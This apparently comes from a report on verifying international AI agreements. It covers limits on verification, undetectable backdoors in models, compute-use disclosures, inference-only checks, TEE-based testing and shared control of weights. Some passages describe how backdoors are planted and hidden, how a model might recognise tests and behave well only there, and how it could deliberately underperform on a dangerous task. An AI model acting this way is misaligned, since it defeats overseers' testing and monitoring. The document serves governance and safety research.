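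People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that a model's purpose cannot be determined from its computation. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives a precise version of the theorem. It concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, so that two programs computing the same function either both have the property or both lack it. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

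Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the reason with programs that must never "open the safe". One program opens the safe only after solving a puzzle, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Another checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Anyone with a perfect checker could use programs like these to work out whether any given computation ever stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all computations.

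Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to a type of neural network, but treats the networks as machines with no fixed limit on their computation. A real language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and can read only a limited amount of text, so a verifier could in principle try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token inputs is 10^5,000, and that number, rather than Rice's theorem, makes the search impossible in practice.

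Pérez-Acle also proved that when programs have a time limit, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program until the limit, but no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached before the time limit is wrong. For programs with *m* bits of memory, the worst case takes on the order of 2^*m* steps. Such cases seem rare, because short tests usually gave the right answer in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. But a verifier also has to worry about programs designed by a cheater.

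Barak and colleagues asked whether some version of Rice's theorem holds for circuits, which, like neural networks, have a fixed size. The obvious version is false because some properties of a circuit's function are easy to check, such as whether it outputs 0 on input 0, which takes a single run. The researchers conjectured instead that if an efficient procedure can decide a property of a circuit's function from the circuit's description, another can decide it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice.

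They left that conjecture open but disproved a stronger one, in which the procedure only has to be right about a restricted group of circuits. Their disproof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. So for some circuits, the description reveals things that no feasible amount of testing would. This suggests that a verifier with access to a model's weights may learn more than one that can only query the model.

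Even with the weights, it is difficult to prove something about every input. A typical property to check is robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the model's answer. For networks built from ReLUs, simple units that replace negative numbers with zero, this check is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), tools that always reach an answer can take exponential time, while faster tools sometimes fail to reach one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge to verify.

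*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that no automatic method can answer such questions for every transformer encoder it considers if the encoders compute with unlimited precision. With fixed precision, as on real chips, a method exists but may take extremely long.

These tools also need a mathematical definition of the property. "No small change alters the answer" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "gives no useful help with a cyberattack". Alder could put a separate filter around the model to block harmful questions and answers, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering either one reliably faces serious computational barriers.

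### Undetectable backdoors

A developer may also hide a property on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank sees only a model that works well on its test data.

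Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about models that sort inputs into two classes:

- If one-way functions exist, a cheater can add such a backdoor to the output of any training procedure, and no efficient test that only queries the model can detect it.
- If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, a cheater can backdoor models trained with a method called random Fourier features, and no efficient test can detect this even with all the weights and the training data.

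A test is "efficient" if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. They also proved a version of the second result for simple ReLU networks, under a different hardness assumption. The lattice assumption is about unstructured lattices, so the attack on structured lattices published in November 2026 doesn't seem to affect it.

The cheater plants the backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights by running the agreed training program on the agreed data and changing only the random numbers. A proof that Alder ran the right program on the right data would not rule out such a backdoor if Alder could choose its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together. In joint training, malicious security can guarantee that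 nobody tampers with the random starting weights, so here a guarantee about the run also rules out one kind of hidden property in the model.

This remedy works when the trainer only supplies computing power. If the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, the trainer chooses the program and can hide something in other ways. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a cheater can convert any network into one that gives exactly the same outputs but does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. The converted network is similar in size and has one extra layer.

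Later work has strengthened these results and shown their limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 results on hiding backdoors from someone who has the weights covered only networks with one hidden layer. It adds that the lattice-based backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because an outsider could efficiently produce manipulated inputs that worked even better than the owner's.

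Their own backdoor works in deep networks and does give its owner an advantage. The owner can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. The backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution as honestly trained weights, so even a test with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish them.

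This resembles the case of identical records. Honestly trained models contain such pairs too, but nobody knows how to find them. The model is backdoored mainly because its trainer knows a secret, and an inspector can't tell that from the weights. The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose other layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The first layer of a language model is normally trained, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

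Some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can detect them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without being able to see the germs. In one example, a program adds two numbers, with wraparound, but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

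The method works because the program never receives the original question, so a cheater can't target it. The idea extends to some prediction tasks, such as those where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Most uses of language models, such as writing software, have no known structure of this kind.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes another limit on the threat. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn this too by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender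 couldn't reconstruct.

This is good news for joint training with malicious security, although the connection is an inference. If the protocol prevents Birch from tampering with the program or the random numbers, Birch can plant a backdoor only through its data. Kaneko's theorem applies if Birch plants it using only the labels, but not if Birch also designs the inputs around a secret key. Alder would also need examples of the trigger, and it may not get any until somebody has used the backdoor.

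When Birch inspects Alder's model and finds no backdoor, it can't conclude that the model has none. However, none of this research shows that a particular frontier model has a backdoor, or that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

### The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical disarmament has a similar problem, because many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

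The definition combines intention with types and quantities, and inspectors can see only the last two. A factory that claims to make pesticide fails the test if it holds a hundred times more of a toxic ingredient than it could use, whatever its managers intend.

The treaty is stricter about equipment for making chemicals that have few peaceful uses. Its definition of a weapons production facility includes, among other things, equipment for the final stage of making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and whose permitted uses require no more than 1 tonne a year. The definition excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne. It also excludes plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3% of the output, if they accept declarations and inspections.

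An equivalent rule for AI might let developers train and run models for permitted purposes, as long as the type of training and the quantity of computing fit those purposes. (This is an illustration, not a published proposal.) "Type" could cover the data, the reward functions and the abilities that testers find in the model. "Quantity" could cover the FLOP used in training and the chip-hours spent running the model. If Birch says it is building a model to sort customer emails, but trains it with 10^26 FLOP and rewards it for finding security flaws, neither the type nor the quantity fits its stated purpose.

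The test would be much weaker for general-purpose models. If Birch declares that it is building a general assistant, almost any data and any amount of computing would fit that description. Quantities also reveal less about models than about chemicals. An army needs a lot of nerve agent to use it on a large scale, and using it reduces the stock. A model is a file that its owner can easily copy and use any number of times. The treaty can ignore plants that make less than a tonne, but an AI agreement that ignored small amounts of computing would miss the two hours of fine-tuning that turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

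The amount of computing used might be more useful for checking how developers run their models. If Alder has 10,000 customers but uses enough chips to serve 10 million, it would need to explain the difference. This comparison could expose a secret large-scale use, such as mass automated propaganda. It wouldn't expose a single cyberattack, which can take very little computing, as the UK institute's tests showed.

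Under the treaty's definition, a stock of chemicals can pass the test of types and quantities and still be a weapon, because its owner intends to use it as one. If a defector or a leaked document reveals that intention, the owner can't defend itself by pointing out that the quantities were normal. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit purposes that no protocol can detect. An employee who learned that a model was meant for a prohibited purpose would then have a clear violation to report, even if every proof about the training run was valid.

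## What can be checked in place of purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention assesses purpose partly by what inspectors can see, and an AI agreement could do the same. Developers could sort their computing by use, allow only certain kinds of job on their chips, have others test the finished model, or let outsiders question their staff. Cryptography can protect some of this evidence, but people still have to interpret it.

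### Sorting computing by use

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. A company might report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. The auditors have to establish that the compute they can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other compute.

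Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI development needs such disclosures, even one that doesn't mention computing, because a company can always break it on chips nobody is watching. If a rule delays the internal use of new models, for instance, auditors have to check that no internal job is running a new model. They also have to check that the company isn't doing its research through its own public product and counting itself as a customer.

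Dean and Larsen describe how this might work. The company logs every job with its chip-hours and details that depend on the type of job. For research, these include the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. For customer requests, the log includes the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

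Their illustration compares a company that develops AI at full speed with one that has deliberately slowed down:

| Use of computing | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
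| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total of the first two rows falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

The answer depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms, making or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases.

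For example, Alder's safety team might create 10,000 hard programming problems to test whether a model could do dangerous research. The same problems would also make excellent training data. The label "safety" may be accurate when the job runs but become wrong a month later, when another team trains a model on the problems. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the other categories to make models much more capable. That seems right, but somebody then has to judge how much each project could contribute to capabilities.

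### Why secure computation protects the sums but not the labels

Alder used 72 million chip-hours last month and labelled 14.4 million of them, or 20%, as capabilities research. It labelled another job of 7.2 million chip-hours "evaluation", but the job's main result was new training data, so it should have counted as capabilities research too. The true share is 30%. If Alder, Birch and Cedar now compute their joint share, malicious security ensures that their inputs are added correctly, but not that Alder's label is right, because the label is part of Alder's input.

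Requiring Alder to commit to each log entry when the job starts would help a little, because it couldn't change the label after learning which jobs the auditors had picked.

The developers could also include the sorting in the agreed function. The protocol would take the committed code and description of each job, run an agreed classifier on them and add up the results. Alder then couldn't change the classifier's verdict, but it would still write the code and the description. A classifier that reads "evaluation suite" and finds code that evaluates models will probably call the job an evaluation. Malicious security guarantees that the classifier ran correctly, not that its answer was right. (This is an extrapolation from the tools, not part of Dean and Larsen's proposal.)

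Their own safeguard relies on human readers. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. In the slowed-down example, other research takes 11% of the company's computing. If 3 of those 11 percentage points are really capabilities research, 30 random picks are practically certain to include some of it. But the company writes the descriptions. If readers recognise only one in 20 of the mislabelled projects, the chance of discovering any is

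1 − (1 − 3/11 × 1/20)^30 ≈ 34%.

The random selection can be perfectly fair. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the 1/20 figure, which depends on how well the readers know the field.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing, Alder could hide 4.3 million chip-hours a month, enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a lot, but the disclosure would still be useful, because a company that reports 20% might really be at 26%, which is far below 66%.

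Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that misclassify capabilities research or move it to outside computers. Neither requires a deliberate lie. When a cap is tight, staff may gradually learn to describe projects in whatever way keeps them below it. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, and to publish the statement in a document that carries penalties for false reporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later moving to financial disclosures. The chief executive and the board would then have a personal reason to ask whether projects are labelled correctly.

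### Allowing only inference

"Safety research" describes why somebody ran a job. An agreement could instead restrict what computation a job performs, whatever its purpose. The most discussed rule of this kind lets monitored chips run approved models but not train new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls checks for compliance with this rule inference-only verification.

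This is easier to check than a rule about research, because the weights of an approved model don't change. Alder can commit to them once, and a verifier can check a random sample of the model's answers by replay or with proofs. For models that run in the cloud, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs less computation in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The operator commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens only the entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. They tested this on an image-recognition network and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without using full proofs, which take minutes. As with other forms of sampling, a small enough change may escape detection.

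The electric current a chip draws may also show whether it is running inference or training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector to recordings of a GPU that was either idle or running inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. However, this method is also vulnerable to input substitution. If the operator secretly trains a model while making the reference recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal, and nobody would get a warning.

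Inference-only rules could make a pause in training much less costly. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that the technical verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers while the pause continued.

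### Limiting the size of each task

A verifier might not even need to know which model is running. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a rule based on the size of each task. Roughly, compartmentalization means a data centre's work splits into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. The researchers argue that inference naturally splits this way but frontier training can't.

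The earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters shows why. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP,

and the text fits into about 30 kilobytes. Training the model takes 1.2 billion times as much computing. Alder could try to cut the training into pieces that are each as small as a conversation, but every piece needs the latest weights. At 2 bytes per weight these take up 800 gigabytes, more than 20 million times as much as the conversation. During inference the weights don't count towards the input limit, because Alder committed to them in advance and they never change.

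The verifier can compare hashes of the data centre's traffic with hashes from a replay, without reading prompts or seeing the weights, as long as the replay shows that each task stayed within the limits. This protects Alder's secrets better than handing the code to an inspector, who would need to read it to decide whether it was training a model.

But somebody has to set the limits. A model that works on a large program for a whole day may read millions of tokens, and customers would complain if the rules banned this. Limits generous enough to allow it also give a cheater more room to disguise training as a series of long conversations. Because the gap is many orders of magnitude wide, limits set within it will probably work for now, but better methods for training with little communication would narrow it.

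### What rules on form let through

An inference-only rule permits every harmful use of an approved model. If Alder gives its flaw-finding model to an intelligence agency, the agency can search for flaws using only inference, and each search may be a small task. The rule prevents Alder from making a more capable model, which is a different goal from preventing misuse of the one it has.

It may not fully achieve that goal either. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks. Alder could generate the attempts on monitored chips and use them to train a model on a much smaller hidden cluster. Developers can also make a system more capable without training it further. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might take only 10^24 if the system makes repeated attempts or reasons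 for longer. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference and rates none of them as adequate against a state that operates the model itself and has strong technical abilities.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers related restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and estimates that developing algorithms to get around them would take at least a year, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. That exception matters because an approved model may be able to do this research, and an inference-only rule would allow it to.

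In December 2026, Lui warned against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she didn't consider it useless. She contrasted it with training verification, which checks that training follows agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOP. Training verification is arguably harder, but it allows some training to continue.

Inference-only checks can support a complete pause, but they can't verify a rule that companies may spend 20% of their computing on capabilities research, since any training would fail the check. If researchers finish only the inference tools, a pause may be the only agreement governments can verify, even if they would prefer a slower pace. But the tools for verifying training are further from completion, and a government that needs verification soon may have to use what is available. Developing inference tools first seems sensible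 to me only if work on the training tools continues.

### Confidential tests on a committed model

Tests of the finished model address what rivals fear more directly than chip-hours do. But they involve secrets on both sides. Alder doesn't want the testers to copy its weights, and the testers don't want Alder to see their questions, because Alder could train the model to give harmless answers to exactly those. A commitment and a TEE, the protected area of a processor described earlier, can deal with both problems:

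1. Alder commits to the weights by filing a hash with an auditor.
2. Both sides read and approve the test program.
3. Alder and the testers send the weights and the questions to the TEE in encrypted form. The TEE hashes the weights again and stops if the result differs from the filed hash.
4. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that contains the hash, the name of the test program and the score.
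5. When Alder later puts the model to use, replay or proofs show that its answers come from weights with the same hash.

Changing a single weight changes the hash, so Alder can't have a weak model tested and then use a stronger one in its place. If it fine-tunes the model for two hours, it needs a new hash and a new test. The hash should also cover the software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, because the same weights can do much more with better software. Cankaya's list of rules that states might agree on includes a similar one, under which developers would commit to all their models, including intermediate versions, and to the surrounding software, without revealing them.

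*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of a joint test in a TEE. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. Transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of the 28-minute session, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The trial didn't hide the model's architecture, and Trask and colleagues expect large clusters to create new ways for secrets to leak.

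An agreement could also use the hash to start a waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer should use a new version of a model only for safety testing until at least 10 days after filing its hash, and that this period might later rise to 90 days. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. The rule would apply only to models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone would have to define "substantially". The auditor can prove when Alder filed a hash, but not that Alder filed one for every model it has.

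Cryptography does not improve the test questions. A TEE will correctly run a test that is too easy or that misses the dangerous ability. The developers also have to agree on a passing score, which is particularly hard for a model that finds security flaws, since a high score means it is good at both defence and attack.

### Models that recognise tests

A commitment shows that the tested model and the model in use are the same. But a model's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, and test questions may differ from real work. If the model can distinguish the two, it may behave well in the test and badly in use, with the same weights.

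Rivals can't assume that a model will behave well in both situations. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), no developer can yet promise that its AI agents will do only what it wants them to do. AISI cites several recent cases in which agents did something else, including one in a test AISI was running.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it detects a test. If it misbehaves in a fraction *b* of its other tasks, and detects a test with probability *s*, testers see misbehaviour in a fraction *b*(1 − *s*) of their trials. For example, if *b* is 2% and *s* is 96%, the fraction is 0.08%. Testers then need about 3,700 trials for a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once, compared with about 150 if the model detected no tests. If the model detects every test, no number of trials is enough.

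The real effect may be much smaller, because a model that identifies a likely test doesn't necessarily behave differently. The effect is also smaller for tests of ability than for tests of conduct, as long as the model performs as well as it can. But a model could deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, and the TEE would sign the low score.

Testers might get around this by picking real customer requests at random from a committed log and running them again inside the TEE, so the questions would not look artificial. This proposal is an extrapolation, and customers would have to agree to it. It would also miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, which is why testers invent artificial ones.

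Developers can also monitor a model as it works, typically by having another AI model read its actions and written reasoning. But AISI reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, so a rival shouldn't assume that monitoring will catch whatever the tests missed.

### Assessors, interviews and whistleblowers

People inside a company can learn its reasons for doing something, which no test of the model can show. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similar access to its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research,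 Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An assessor with good access could ask why a job labelled "evaluation" took 7.2 million chip-hours, read what the team wrote when it planned the job, and find out who used the results. These findings would be better evidence of whether the label is accurate than anything in the log. But Birch sees only the published report. Birch most wants to know about Alder's training, and those are the details Alder has the best reason to call confidential. Birch therefore has to trust the assessor's judgement about whether what the report leaves out is important.

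Cryptography could make redactions easier to dispute. Before showing the report to Alder, the assessor could publish a hash of the full text. In a later dispute, an arbitrator could read the original, check it against the hash and see what Alder had removed. The arbitrator would still have to decide whether Alder was right to remove it. Neither company has announced anything like this.

Assessors can't be everywhere, so an agreement might also rely on information from ordinary staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, unlike most of the devices Baker and colleagues discuss. To protect trade secrets, they suggest limiting whistleblowing to narrowly defined subjects and non-public channels. Interviewers can question employees separately and look for contradictions.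 Better lie detectors might help one day, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If *k* people know and each reports it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 1%:

| Secret project | People who know | Chance of a report |
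|---|---|---|
| Building and running a hidden cluster | 200 | 87% |
| Mislabelling a large research project | 20 | 18% |
| Fine-tuning a finished model for a forbidden use | 5 | 5% |

The numbers are invented, and colleagues rarely decide independently, since they talk to each other and fear the same employer. Still, staff evidence probably works best against large projects, while a change of purpose may involve only a few people whom management has chosen carefully.

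Cryptography can protect a whistleblower. With a group signature, for example, an employee can prove that a message comes from somebody on Alder's staff without revealing who wrote it. If the message includes a document, a hash that Alder filed earlier can prove the document is genuine. The employee can still misunderstand a project or invent a story about it, so investigators have to look for other evidence before they accuse anyone.

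### A model that nobody holds alone

In all of these arrangements, the developer keeps its model and others look for signs of misuse. In one other arrangement, a protocol controls the use itself. If Alder and Birch train a model inside SPDZ, they don't have to reveal the weights at the end. Each can keep its random-looking shares, so that neither can run the model without the other.

To ask a question, Alder splits it into shares, as it did with its chip-hours. Alder and Birch then carry out the model's additions and multiplications on the shares, check the tags, and reveal the answer only to Alder. Birch learns neither the question nor the answer. If Birch refuses to take part, Alder gets no answer. With malicious security, Alder can't secretly turn an approved computation into one that reveals the weights.

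A group of more than two developers can choose how many of them must agree before the model runs. SPDZ requires all of them to agree, so any one of the six developers in the earlier examples could block every query, perhaps just to hurt a competitor's business. Other forms of secret sharing would let any four of the six run the model, but four developers could also collude to reconstruct the weights and use them without asking the other two.

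The amount of computation is a problem here, as it is in joint training, though a less extreme one. A 100-token answer from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^13 multiplications. If each needs its own triple, preparing the triples would take more than 16,000 years at SPDZ's 2012 speed, or 60 days if protocols and hardware have together become 100,000 times faster since. For a model with 10 million parameters, the 60 days would fall to about two minutes. Specialised protocols could be faster, but a frontier model run in shares is not yet a realistic product.

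TEEs offer a version with less overhead. The developers could keep the weights encrypted, split the key between them, and release it only to a TEE running a program that both have approved. Trask and colleagues report that using a TEE on a GPU slows computation by less than 5%, although the earlier measurements with several GPUs showed a far larger slowdown. But a developer who breaks into the TEE once can copy the weights and use them from then on without anyone's consent.

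Either version works only if nobody has a complete copy of the model to begin with. If Alder trains a model alone and then splits it into shares, Birch can't know that Alder deleted the original. Alder might also build a copy by asking the shared model many questions and training another model on the answers, so the developers would need to limit the number of queries.

Birch also has to choose between reading Alder's questions, which reveals what Alder is working on, and approving them without seeing them. The developers could instead include a rule in the agreed function, so that the protocol checks each question and runs the model only if the question passes. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* similarly suggests using trusted hardware to enforce restrictions in the process that runs the model, as an alternative to monitoring users' chats.

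For the flaw-finding model, the rule might be that it examines only software whose maker has signed a request. (This is an illustration, not a published proposal.) Alder would then have to forge a signature to examine someone else's program without their consent. This is a much stronger restriction than a promise to use the model for defence. But the protocol would not control how the results were used. A software company could sign a genuine request, receive a list of real flaws, and pass the list to an intelligence agency before repairing anything. Foreign networks that run the same software would be vulnerable until the repair arrived.
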